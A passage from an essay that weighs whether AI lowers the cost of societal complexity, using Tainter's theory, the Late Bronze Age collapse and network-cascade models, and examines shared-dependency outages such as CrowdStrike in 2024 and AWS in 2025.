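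The subsidy could even drive its own growth if AI speeds up research on AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether this is already happening. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated that the company's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, and thought AI had probably caused much of the gain, but had no decisive evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the assessment found no strong diminishing returns. Outsiders can't check the assessment very well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

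Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three links. Better models supply more research labour, more labour increases research effort, and more effort produces better models. Falling research productivity of the kind Bloom and colleagues describe would weaken the last link. Davidson now thinks that link is somewhat stronger than he previously believed, because part of the recent acceleration came from progress becoming easier. He still finds it plausible that a shortage of computing power for experiments will weaken the second link.

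Most of this evidence comes from problems whose answers can be checked quickly. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of their problems, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54, though four problems are too few to be sure of the drop. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) instead found, across more than 90,000 research proposals, that models were better at identifying the directions human researchers went on to pursue than at turning them into concrete approaches.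 Whichever is right, making answers easier to produce raises the return to society only if the questions are worth asking.

### What AI adds to the bill

The most visible resource AI consumes is electricity. The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures that Enlit World reported in April 2026. The agency expects them to use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase, as Asianet Newsable reported in November. Electricity use would then grow by roughly 16 percent a year.

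Capital spending is rising faster. The 2026 plans that Fortune listed in October 2026 for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta total as much as $740 billion. Tom's Hardware put the 2025 figure at about $410 billion. Not all of this spending is for AI, and a data centre that opens this year should operate for many more. High spending now could therefore still bring good returns later, but it raises the benefit that AI has to deliver.

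In *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth*, Girard, Rio and Couillet (2025) apply Tainter's framework to computing as a whole. They argue that complex societies demand more computing, which in turn lets them become more complex. The hardware is itself extremely complex. Digital devices contain up to 50 chemical elements, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the machines that can etch the finest chips. Girard and colleagues concede that complexity solves problems and makes life more comfortable, but say it now consumes immense amounts of minerals and fossil energy. Their literature review is a poor guide to whether the benefits outweigh this consumption, because they excluded articles that took growth or the current digital model as their starting point.

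When AI makes something easier to produce, it can also create work for other people. In October 2026 the preprint server arXiv, where scientists post papers before journals review them, limited each submitter to two papers a month. In its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv explained that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and that moderators were seeing more papers of narrow scope. Times Higher Education reported in November that submissions had still risen to a record 42,152 in October. AI saved submitters much of the effort of writing a paper but gave moderators more work, and arXiv responded with a new rule that somebody now has to enforce. This resembles the pattern Tainter described, though the irrigation canals in his account produced food, while the value of the additional papers is unknown.

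### Which measure would settle it

On Tainter's terms, the return on AI is its extra benefit divided by all its extra costs, whoever pays them. The benchmark results leave out many of these costs. The $282 cost of a run in Jaffe and Sherburn's experiment is based on what the model's maker charges, which may not cover the full cost of developing the model, and it omits costs to third parties, such as pollution.

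Even knowing the full price would not be enough to tell whether AI raises or lowers the returns to complexity, because people use more of a thing when it gets cheaper. A laboratory that replaces one expert run with one model run gets a comparable result for about 3 percent of the cost. But it could instead spend as much as the expert run costs on 32 model runs, and the return would then depend on what it learns from the other 31.

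National productivity statistics cover the whole economy, but they measure something slightly different. American output per hour of work rose 2.1 percent between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That was at the low end of its range over the previous two years. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, though only 0.3 percent in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly rates fluctuate, so the yearly figure is the better guide, and it shows no productivity boom from AI.

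That is weak evidence against a subsidy, because firms may take years to reorganise around a new technology and much of AI's progress is only months old. Rapid growth would also be weak evidence for a subsidy, because output per hour doesn't account for the electricity and machinery used, and building a data centre counts as output before the centre has solved any problem.

Total factor productivity, which divides output by labour, capital and other inputs together, is closer to what Tainter means. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release* covers 2025, which is too early to include most of the gains in AI research described above. The measure also leaves out pollution and the unpaid time of people who sort through bad submissions. For now, AI has clearly made some kinds of problem easier to solve, but the available statistics can't show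 whether it has raised the return to complexity for society as a whole.

### How a temporary subsidy could leave a society more exposed

Even if AI has lowered the cost of maintaining complexity, a society could still end up more fragile, depending on what it does with the savings. In the earlier worked example, complexity C brought a benefit of 20√C and cost C to maintain. Now let C be what the same organisation would cost if people ran all of it, and suppose AI can run it for half or a quarter of that.

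| Society | C | Benefit | Surplus with AI | Surplus if AI stops and people take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI halves costs, no expansion | 100 | 200 | 150 | 100 |
| AI halves costs, expansion to the new best point | 400 | 400 | 200 | 0 |
| AI cuts costs by three quarters, expansion to the new best point | 1,600 | 800 | 400 | −800 |

When AI stops, the society that stayed at C = 100 loses only the savings from AI and returns to its earlier position. The one that grew to C = 400 has no surplus in a normal year, so any bad harvest puts it in deficit. At C = 1,600, people would have to spend twice the society's output to maintain it. Each expansion made sense while AI was cheap, because it produced the largest surplus available, but the more AI saved, the larger the shortfall when it stopped. The example also optimistically assumes that people can take over the work. If they have forgotten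 how, the benefit falls as well.

A return to the old price would have the same effect as AI failing. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more cash than their businesses brought in. If investors stopped covering the difference, users might have to pay much more for models that worked as well as before.

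A good objection to treating AI as temporary is that running a trained model doesn't use it up, the way burning coal or spending plunder does. This makes AI more like the steam engine than a conquered treasury. But the model still needs electricity and chips, and new chips depend on the elaborate supply chain that Girard and colleagues describe. A society that used AI to run that supply chain would need working AI to get the chips its AI runs on.

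AI might also help a society to simplify. The first version of the Riemann proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Five days later somebody posted a 76,000-line version, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports that outside computer checks confirmed it too. Proofs are unusually easy to shorten safely because a computer can check at once whether they still work. There is no such test for a tax code or a hospital's procedures, and Girard and colleagues argue that "ratchet effects" make societies slow to give up a technology once they have organised themselves around it.

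So far, people seem to be using at least some of the savings for expansion. arXiv needed its cap because some researchers who could write papers faster wrote more of them. A government could avoid the worst outcomes in the table by keeping enough trained people to run its essential services without AI, but it would have to pay them every year, and the expense would look wasteful in most years.

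## The Late Bronze Age collapse and the spread of failure between states

Tainter's theory concerns collapse within a society, but the argument from precedent also claims that one society's failure can bring down others that relied on it. The best-known ancient candidate for this is the Late Bronze Age collapse, in which several states that traded and made treaties with one another broke down within a few decades of 1200 BC. Droughts or wars that hit each state separately could produce a similar series of failures, so telling whether collapse spread from state to state takes evidence of how much the states depended on one another and which fell first.

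### Palaces, copper and tin

Much of the economy of the eastern Mediterranean and the Near East passed through palaces and temples. In *The Late Bronze Age Collapse, A Very Brief Introduction*, the historian Bret Devereaux describes states in which the king and the temples owned most of the land. They took the farmers' surplus as rent, used it to support soldiers, officials and craftsmen, and distributed what the craftsmen made. Private trade existed but seems to have been fairly small. A run of bad harvests was therefore a political problem as well as a food shortage. It left the king with less grain for the people who kept him in power, and his subjects could blame him for the weather because he was responsible for keeping the gods friendly.

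Rulers also needed bronze for their armies. Bronze is about 90 percent copper and 10 percent tin, which rarely occur in the same place. According to Linkov, Galaitsi and colleagues (2024), in *Are civilizations destined to collapse?*, the copper came from Cyprus and the tin from Turkey or Central Asia. Newer evidence from tin ores and artefacts, including finds from Mediterranean shipwrecks, adds south-west Britain as a major supplier of tin, as Antiquity's *Did British tin make the European Bronze Age?* (2025) reports. Roberts and Williams (2025), in *Bronze Age Britain traded tin with the Mediterranean, shows new study*, describe the tin ores of Cornwall and Devon as by far the richest and most accessible.

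States traded many other goods along with metals. *Navigating the precipice* (Galaitsi, Trump and colleagues, 2025) cites the Uluburun shipwreck as evidence of routes that carried copper, tin, raw glass, grain, fruit and spices from at least seven states. Linkov and colleagues count at least 175 known or inferred exchanges among 28 states before the collapse, including royal marriages, military aid, wars and the spread of disease.

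It is less clear how quickly a state would have suffered without tin. Bronze lasts for years, smiths could melt down old objects, and a ruler cut off from one source might have bought from another. Tin gave rulers a strong reason to stay in contact, but grain had to arrive every year, so a break in the food supply could have brought a palace down much sooner.

### What fell and what survived

Devereaux dates the core of the collapse to between about 1220 and 1170 BC. The first signs of trouble appeared in Greece, where Thebes suffered destruction around 1250 and several palaces strengthened their fortifications. Nearly all the Greek palace centres burned or stopped functioning between about 1200 and 1180, and their writing system, Linear B, disappeared. The town at Tiryns outlasted its palace and shrank slowly, while Athens was inhabited throughout.

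The Hittites in Anatolia were already under pressure from Assyria and Egypt. Their empire broke up in the early twelfth century BC and was gone by about 1170. Troy's inhabitants rebuilt their city after it burned, but nobody rebuilt the Hittite capital, Hattusa.

Ugarit, a trading city on the Syrian coast whose king was a Hittite vassal, burned in about 1190 BCE. The fire baked the clay tablets in its archives, which include the king's desperate requests for Hittite reinforcements against an enemy he did not name. Farther south, Byblos, Sidon and Tyre escaped destruction. Byblos and Sidon remained important cities, and Tyre, then a minor town, later became one of the leading ports of the Phoenicians, the seafaring people of what is now Lebanon.

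Egypt had a civil war in about 1188. Its next major ruler, Ramesses III, fought off Libyans from the west and then the "Sea Peoples", a modern name for several groups that Egyptian inscriptions describe as invaders. The Egyptian state survived but lost most of its power abroad, and the dynasty ended in 1077. Assyria lost territory without collapsing. Babylonia declined, stabilised by the 1160s, and then fell to the Elamites, its eastern neighbours, in the 1150s.

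Devereaux thinks the destruction followed a more complicated chronology than the wave described in older accounts, which began in the Aegean, crossed Anatolia and moved down the coast to Egypt. Ugarit, for example, fell after the first of the Greek palaces but before the last.

### Three dry years in Anatolia

The best-dated shock in this period is a drought. *Severe multi-year drought coincident with Hittite collapse around 1198–1196 bc* (Manning, Kocik and colleagues, 2023) uses juniper timbers excavated at Gordion, about 230 kilometres west of Hattusa, to build a year-by-year record from about 1775 to 748 BC. For the years around 1200 BC, the record is based on 23 samples from about 18 trees.

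Manning and colleagues first measured the width of the juniper rings. Junipers in this region grow less when the late spring and summer rains fail, and those rains also matter for grain. The nearest modern weather station recorded less than 250 millimetres of rain, too little to grow cereals, in 6.25 percent of the years between 1929 and 2009. They therefore treated the narrowest 6.25 percent of the rings as years of probable harvest failure. Between 1270 and 1135 BC, such years occurred consecutively only once, in the three years from 1198 to 1196.

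The 701 years analysed included three runs of three bad years. If bad years came at random, a run of three would start only about once in 4,000 years. Droughts therefore seem to have come in clusters, although part of the clustering may arise because trees can take time to recover from a drought. Traditional farmers in the region prepared for one bad year, so these clusters were especially dangerous.

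They also measured carbon isotopes in the wood of four of the trees. In dry weather a tree closes the pores in its leaves to save water, and its new wood then contains a slightly larger share of carbon-13, a heavier form of carbon. The isotopes indicate dry conditions from about 1232 to 1192 BC, which peaked around 1195. Since this measurement doesn't depend on how much the tree grew, a cause other than drought is less likely to explain the narrow rings.

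The drought's dates could be wrong by about three years either way, which is precise for this period. The date of the Hittite collapse is much less certain. The last known king came to the throne in about 1207, and an Egyptian inscription of either 1188 or 1177 lists the Hittites among the fallen. The drought falls between these dates, but nobody knows whether the court left Hattusa before, during or after it. Excavations show that the court had already left when the city burned. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish direct causation, and conclude that the drought contributed to the collapse but was not its only cause.

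The Hittite heartland would have had trouble getting help because it lay far from the sea, and carrying grain in bulk over land was impractical. Some texts contain hints that Ugarit and other ports, which had troubles of their own, held back shipments. If so, a shortage in one state made the famine in another worse, which is the kind of link that the cascade account requires. Even then, the ports would have been failing to help a state that was already in trouble after drought struck.

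A region-wide drought could explain several collapses without any cascade. Stockholm University's *Unravelling the climate behind the collapse of Bronze Age civilizations* (2026) describes a climate simulation of the past 8,000 years by Katherine Power and Qiong Zhang. In their simulation, the worst eastern Mediterranean droughts came when natural cycles in the Atlantic coincided with a drying trend lasting millennia. This helps explain a severe drought around 1200 BC, but not how people responded to it. Power told Quinlan (2026), in *What 'The Odyssey' can teach us about climate chaos*, that researchers don't necessarily know why people moved at the time.

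Devereaux points to a pattern that favours climate as a cause. Greece, Anatolia and the Levant, which relied on rain, suffered more than Egypt and Mesopotamia, which relied more on irrigation. Irrigation can't be the whole explanation, though, because Assyria went through a century or more of drought without collapsing.

### A model of the cascade

Linkov and colleagues built a network model to find out whether failure could have spread from state to state. The team included the archaeologist Eric Cline, whose book *1177 BC* popularised the idea of a general collapse and supplied most of the data. The network has ten nodes: Assyria, Babylonia, Canaan, Crete, Cyprus, Egypt, mainland Greece, the Hittites, western Anatolia and Ugarit.

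The network has a political layer, made up of friendly relations and defence treaties, and a commercial layer, made up of trade. The researchers graded every link from 1 to 4 for strength and kept only those graded 3 or 4, which left 21 political links and 27 commercial ones out of a possible 45 in each layer. On average, a state had about four political partners and five trading partners.

A state stays stable only if it meets both of these conditions:

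1. It has political links to at least two other stable states.
2. It keeps at least a third of its original commercial links with stable states.

A state that fails either condition drops out of both layers. This is a standard way to model networks that depend on each other. The researchers remove one or more states, then repeatedly check the rest against the two conditions and remove any that fail, until no more do. They measure the damage as the share of the other states that fall. If they remove one state and one of the other nine then fails, the damage is 11 percent.

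Removing a single state caused no further damage in eight of the ten cases. In the other two, one more state fell. (Linkov and colleagues name the Hittites and mainland Greece as the two harmful cases, but they also give mainland Greece as an example of a harmless one.)

There are 45 ways to remove two of the ten states. In 27 of them no other state fell, and in another 15 only one or two of the remaining eight did. But removing Egypt and Ugarit left only three states stable, and removing the Hittites along with either Egypt or Ugarit made the entire network collapse.

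Linkov and colleagues rule out the joint loss of the Hittites and Egypt as history, since Egypt survived. They consider the loss of the Hittites and Ugarit plausible because both did fall at around the same time and neither recovered. In the model, the cascade from that pair goes as follows:

| Stage | Who falls in the model | Why | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Hittites, Ugarit | Removed by the researchers | Both collapsed |
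| 1 | Western Anatolia, Cyprus, Canaan | Too few political links | Western Anatolia and southern Canaan collapsed; Cyprus adapted |
| 2 | Mainland Greece, Crete | Too little trade | Both collapsed |
| 3 | Egypt | Loses six of its eight trading partners | Survived in a weaker state |
| 4 | Assyria, Babylonia | Lose Egypt | Both survived |

### How far the model can be trusted

Some of this result comes from the choice of settings. Linkov and colleagues required two political links for stability because no other requirement gave a non-trivial result. With one, the network was too robust to be interesting, and with three, it collapsed before they had removed anything. They also left out 9 of the 30 political links and 35 of the 89 one-way trade flows to make the network sparse enough to test. These were the weaker links, which a state in trouble might have turned to.

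The trade condition is less arbitrary, because requiring half or two-thirds of the links gave similar results. But the paper reports no test below a third. Egypt kept two of its eight trading partners until the last stage, so it would have met a requirement of a quarter.

The model therefore can't show that the real network was fragile enough to collapse, because the researchers chose settings under which it could. It does show that a network can survive the loss of any one member, and of most pairs, yet collapse completely when it loses two particular members. Examining each state separately, or how well the network had coped with earlier troubles, would not reveal this danger.

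The model's rules alone determine the last stage of the cascade. Each state needs two political links to survive, but when only two states remain, they can have only one link between them, so both must fall however strong they are. In reality, Assyria and Babylonia lasted because a state with few allies can still collect taxes and feed an army.

The cascade also fits the record poorly. Linkov and colleagues rejected the loss of the Hittites and Egypt as the starting point because Egypt had survived, but their preferred cascade destroys Egypt too. After the Hittites and Ugarit, it brings down eight more states, only four of which are on the team's own list of societies that failed catastrophically, no better than random guessing would do on average.

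The order of the cascade fits the record better. Egypt, Assyria and Babylonia fall last in the simulation, and they were the great powers that actually survived. Linkov and colleagues see this as some corroboration of the model, and Devereaux's contrast between rain and irrigation would also lead one to expect it. But in the model Greece falls because Ugarit is lost, whereas some Greek palaces had already fallen before Ugarit did.

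The strength of the links also depends on which records have survived. Linkov and colleagues gave only one city, Ugarit, its own node in the network, because it left so much evidence. Ugarit was important to trade, but it may look more central than other ports partly because fire preserved its archives. The team also tried a version in which a state fell if it lost its only source of an essential material. This would have been a better test of the dependence on tin, but they abandoned it because they did not know enough about who traded what.

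Their argument holds up best on coincidence. The network could survive one loss, so the danger lay in losing two important states close together, which a changing climate made more likely. If the Hittites and Ugarit each had a 5 percent chance of failing in a given decade, independently of each other, the chance of both failing would be 0.25 percent. If a drought raised each state's chance to 25 percent, the chance of both failing would rise to 6.25 percent. A fivefold increase in the risk to each state would therefore make losing both 25 times as likely. The true risk was probably higher still, because the king of Ugarit depended on the Hittites for protection and the two failures were therefore not independent.

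The same team, Galaitsi and colleagues, returned to the subject in 2025 without running a new simulation. They combined their earlier result with the economist Kenneth Arrow's work on how many people an environment can support and Tainter's theory of falling returns. In their account, drought and institutions that took many resources to maintain weakened each society from within, and the network then spread the damage. The two mechanisms could work together, since a state that has used up its reserves has less to send to a neighbour in trouble. But they do not measure falling returns in any Bronze Age state, so the combination remains a suggestion.

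### How many cities really fell

All of this assumes that there was a wave of destruction to explain. In *Destruction and Its Impact on Ancient Societies*, Millek (2023) checked that assumption against the excavation reports. He found 153 claims of destruction around 1200 BC, at 148 sites, in 150 years of archaeological literature, and judged 94 of the claims, or 61 percent, to be false.

The false claims fall into three groups. In 33 cases the destruction was real but happened before 1225 BC or after 1175 BC. The great buildings of Hazor, in northern Israel, burned in the first half of the thirteenth century BC. In 35 cases archaeologists had assumed a destruction on thin evidence. At Acco, on the coast of Israel, the ash taken as a sign of destruction came from a kiln. The other 26 were citation errors. The historian Robert Drews put Kition in Cyprus on an influential map of destroyed cities,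 but the article he cited reports major rebuilding there and no sign of violence.

Such claims persist. The 2025 paper by Galaitsi and colleagues still names Ashdod and Tell Tweini as destroyed in the collapse, two years after Millek listed both destructions as false.

Millek also doubts the usual story about the Sea Peoples. In the inscription that describes their advance, Ramesses III uses a word for the conquered lands that means "split" or "chopped", not the usual Egyptian word for destroying a city. He never mentions Ugarit or Canaan. He does say that the invaders ruined Amurru, in Syria, but three years earlier he had boasted of reducing it to ashes himself.

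Millek accepts that 59 destructions happened, including those at Ugarit, Hattusa, Mycenae and Pylos, though some barely affected the site. Kings had been burning each other's cities throughout the period. Millek adds that nobody has counted the destructions of earlier centuries in the same way, so nobody can say that the years around 1200 were unusually violent.

These findings weaken the case for a sudden wave of failures more than the case for a collapse. Without most of the reported fires, there is much less evidence that the failures came close together. But a palace can lose its staff, taxes and scribes without a fire, and the court at Hattusa left before the city burned. The number of occupied settlements in Greece also fell steeply over the following two centuries, which is evidence of a collapse regardless of how many were destroyed.

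Millek challenges the cascade account more directly by questioning how much the regions depended on each other. He agrees that they were in contact, but he sees too little evidence that the failure of one would break the others. Imported Mycenaean pottery was mostly negligible in quantity and spread over two centuries. A defender of the cascade account could answer that pottery is a poor guide to the metal trade, since a few tonnes of tin could supply an army and leave almost no trace because people reuse it. But the lack of traces also makes the strength of the metal trade, the most important link between the regions, largely guesswork.

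### Dates too loose to show a chain reaction

To show that failure spread from one state to the next, historians need dates precise enough to put the events in order. Knapp and Manning (2016) argue in *Crisis in Context* that the available dates are not precise enough. The changes grouped together as the collapse were spread over nearly 150 years, from the middle of the thirteenth century BC to the end of the twelfth, and over about six million square kilometres. Knapp and Manning find no single explanation for all of them. They also describe the precise dates in Cline's book, including the year in its title, as best guesses that link events "too smoothly".

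Knapp and Manning make the same complaint about the climate evidence. The best dating available in 2014, from Tell Tweini in Syria, could place the last wet spell before the drought only between about 1310 and 1106 BC. Kaniewski, Van Campo and colleagues (2013), in *Environmental Roots of the Late Bronze Age Crisis*, used a sediment core from Cyprus to connect the crisis with climate. Knapp and Manning point out that only three radiocarbon dates supported the core's timeline, and that these barely constrain the dates after 1300 BC. With margins this wide, a drought could have come a generation before or after a city fell.

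Sturt Manning, who wrote that criticism with Bernard Knapp, later led the study of the Gordion junipers. That study supplied the yearly record that the earlier work had lacked, but only for central Anatolia, and conditions elsewhere may have differed. *Earliest millet cultivation reflects steppe connections, dietary flexibility, and resilience* cites recent reviews of the climate evidence, which found that drought, cold and unpredictable seasons affected different regions in different ways. Knapp and Manning argue that even where climate played a part, the immediate causes of the destruction were mostly human.

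In an article for the American Society of Overseas Research (ASOR), Cline concedes that each area fell at a slightly different time and took its own path afterwards. But he insists that the way of life of the previous three centuries ended shortly after 1200 BC. Devereaux agrees that it ended and knows of no scholar who denies that there was a collapse, although scholars still dispute its scale.

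Both also argue that collapse spread from one state to another. Devereaux thinks that collapsing areas sent refugees and raiders into neighbouring ones, and that rulers everywhere lost access to bronze and to the luxuries that kept their nobles loyal. Cline, quoted in Bible History Daily, lists drought, famine, earthquakes, invasions, rebellions and possibly disease, and thinks that several of these in quick succession would have had "domino and multiplier effects". For example, people from a fallen city could turn to piracy and attack the trade that the remaining cities depended on.

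This version is more believable than a chain of collapses because it doesn't need one key state to fall first, but it is harder to test, since almost any order of events would fit. The surviving letters partly support it. During the famine, the king of Ugarit wrote to the pharaoh to beg for grain, so states could also turn to each other for help. That help could fail when several states ran short at once.

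The Late Bronze Age collapse supports the argument from precedent less strongly than the usual story suggests. There is good evidence that several connected states failed in the same period, and fairly good evidence that drought put at least one of them under severe strain. The connections between these states plausibly made things worse, but nobody has shown that they caused most of the damage.

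### Why some states lasted

The fates of the surviving societies offer another way to judge how much the connections between states mattered. Cline's later book compares eight societies, as summarised in Science News' *‘After 1177 B.C.’ describes how societies fared when the Bronze Age ended*. Assyria and Babylonia kept their social systems but took centuries to regain their former prominence. The Phoenicians grew amid the disorder. Egypt survived, but it was diminished and had a lower standard of living.

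The reasons for survival seem to differ from one state to the next. Egypt had farmland in several environments, so the less affected areas could support the rest. Its officials in Canaan also prepared by breeding hardier cattle and expanding grain production as the climate dried. The Phoenicians took over trade that Ugarit had once handled. Assyria eventually went to war to seize goods it had previously traded for, doing terrible harm to its neighbours. That change may explain its revival in the ninth century BC, but it came too late to explain why Assyria still existed in 1150.

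These explanations all came after the fact, and almost any survivor will have had some useful trait. A fair test is whether the states that collapsed had the same traits. The Hittite state collapsed despite its granaries, reservoirs and long experience of drought, and Cyprus fared better than Greece despite depending heavily on trade.

The Hittite lands allow a better comparison because part of the empire survived when the centre did not. Hittite kings had let relatives and local rulers govern much of their territory. When the centre failed, a branch of the royal family went on ruling at Carchemish, in northern Syria, and other small kingdoms grew up around it. These states were quite different in character from the empire, but they already had their own rulers and officials and could carry on without orders from Hattusa.

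## Shared dependence on a few AI systems

The dates of the Bronze Age collapse are too imprecise to show whether failure spread from state to state or one drought struck several of them. The first would be a cascade, in which each failure removes support from something else until that fails too. The second would be a common-cause failure, in which several systems fail at once because they rely on the same thing, even if they are otherwise unconnected. The two are easier to tell apart in modern technology failures, because companies publish timelines of them to the minute. A society that relies on a few AI systems could fail in either way.

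### How sharing changes the odds

Suppose ten hospitals each rely on an AI system that has a 1 percent chance of failing on any given day. The chance that all ten lose their AI system on the same day depends on how many of them use the same system.

| Arrangement | At least one hospital fails | All ten fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate systems | 9.6% of days | One day in 100 billion billion |
| Two models, five hospitals each | 2% of days | One day in 10,000 |
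| One model for all ten | 1% of days | One day in 100 |

The average number of failures is the same in every row, one hospital every ten days. Sharing a model makes days with any failures rarer. But when one hospital fails alone, the other nine can take its patients, which is impossible when all ten fail together. A manager who looks only at one hospital won't notice the difference, because its risk is 1 percent in every row. If the shared model is slightly more reliable than the alternatives, every manager has a good reason to choose it.

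Even a small amount of sharing matters. If the hospitals buy ten different systems, but all ten run in one data centre that accounts for a tenth of each hospital's risk, the hospitals will all fail together about once every 1,000 days, or a little under three years. Counting suppliers can therefore make a group of hospitals look much safer than it is.

### Why coupled networks fail suddenly

Cascades are harder to calculate because the damage depends on how each failure affects everything else. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) gives the mathematics for two networks that depend on each other, using the example of a power grid and the computers that control it. Each power station needs a particular computer for its instructions, and that computer needs the station for its electricity.

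In the model, a node (a power station or a computer) works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network. The researchers destroy a random share of the power stations. The computers that relied on those stations fail, which cuts off some other computers from the rest of their network. Those computers also fail, and so do the power stations paired with them, which cuts off more stations. The process repeats until a round causes no further failures.

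The table applies their equations to very large random networks in which a node has four links on average.

| Nodes destroyed at the start | Still working in a single network | Still working in each of two coupled networks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | None |

The single network shrinks steadily and doesn't break up completely until it has lost 75 percent of its nodes. The coupled networks do only a little worse at first, but once the initial loss passes about 38.6 percent, failures keep spreading until the networks collapse entirely. Below that point, each round of failures is smaller than the one before, so the damage stops spreading. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of the field, describes the same contrast between gradual and abrupt breakdown. Surviving smaller losses would therefore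 give an operator of coupled networks little warning of a collapse.

Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs, the nodes with many links, stop being an advantage when networks are coupled. A single network with a few hubs usually survives random damage well, because most failures hit minor nodes. In coupled networks, a hub may depend on a minor node and fail with it, as a large data centre could if it relied on one poorly connected substation.

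The simulation of Bronze Age states by Linkov and colleagues is the same kind of model and has a similar weakness. In both models, a node that loses what it needs fails completely, with no backup or repair. A data centre with its own generators, or a grid that engineers can run by hand, is less tightly coupled. Parshani, Buldyrev and colleagues later found that weaker coupling makes the breakdown gradual again, a result cited in *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Networks with Multiple Supply-Demand Links and Functionality Thresholds* (2017).

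The model also gives little support to the idea that a trivial fault could bring everything down, at least while networks have plenty of spare links. Collapse requires the loss of more than a third of the nodes when there are four links per node, but only about 6 percent when there are 2.6. Whether AI makes collapse more likely by this route therefore depends on how many power companies come to need AI to operate, and on how many spare connections they keep once AI has made them look wasteful. These two factors may change together.

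### CrowdStrike, July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, its software for detecting cyberattacks. The update caused a memory error that crashed Windows. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the update was live for only 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* gives Microsoft's estimate that it affected about 8.5 million machines.

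That was less than 1 percent of all Windows devices, but many belonged to organisations that a lot of people rely on. The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown* reports that television stations went off the air and hospitals cancelled appointments. According to *CrowdStrike failure*, airlines cancelled more than 3,000 flights within, into or out of the United States that day, and clinicians at some hospitals went back to pen and paper.

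This was almost purely a common-cause failure. The hospitals and airlines went down because they had all installed the same program and received the same bad file from it, not because they brought each other down. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today’s Outage* explains that machines running Linux or macOS did not use that file and kept working. An organisation with a mixture of machines therefore lost only some of them.

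Recovery took far longer than finding and withdrawing the file. Many machines were stuck in a restart loop, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that on 29 July, ten days after the update, the number of Windows machines online was about 99 percent of its previous level. That number normally varies by about 1 percent from week to week, so recovery was more or less complete by then.

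### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

A failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage, began with a common cause and then became a cascade. It started in the company's Northern Virginia region at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the software that updates the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service.

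For safety, AWS ran three independent copies of the program that installs new address lists. One copy fell behind and installed an old list over a newer one. Another copy, which was clearing out old lists at the time, then deleted the list that had just been installed. This left the database without an address, so nothing could find it, and the software could not repair the error by itself. Keeping several copies protects against one of them breaking, but this fault came from how the copies interacted.

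Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m. By then a second system, which depends on the database to track AWS's physical servers, had lost contact with many of them. It tried to reconnect to them all at once and fell so far behind that its attempts timed out and had to be queued again. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers fixed it at 5:28 a.m. by limiting new work and restarting machines. A backlog of network settings then made healthy equipment fail automatic health checks, which took it out of service.

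AWS says the disruption ended at 2:20 p.m., about fourteen and a half hours after it began, though some customers of its data-analysis service had to wait until the next morning for it to recover. The addresses were missing for less than a fifth of that time. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), which measured the outage from outside AWS, lists Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among the affected services. The monitoring company Ookla received more than 17 million reports of problems with services run by 3,500 organisations, according to *A single point of failure triggered the Amazon outage affecting millions*.

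Geographical separation helped less than customers might have expected. Customers with copies of their database in other regions could still use them, and servers already running in Virginia kept working. But for an hour and a half, some users of the data-analysis service could not run queries anywhere in the world, because one step in checking their identity always went through Virginia, the kind of dependency that is easy to miss until something breaks. AWS's support site moved to another region as planned but then blocked legitimate customers.

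### Three AI services in one morning

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed for some users at about the same time on 3 September 2026. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the companies' explanations. OpenAI found a routing error that lasted from about 7:43 to 8:17 a.m. Pacific time, and had more trouble later. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem that ended by 9:16 a.m. Some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours, and SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reports more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT in the United States.

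It isn't clear whether the outages had a common cause. SpaceXAI apologised to unnamed "impacted compute partners", so the Memphis outage affected other companies. OpenAI's routing error sounds like a separate fault. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the companies share some dependency that outsiders can't see. An outage could also cascade if people whose usual model has failed switch to a rival and overload it.

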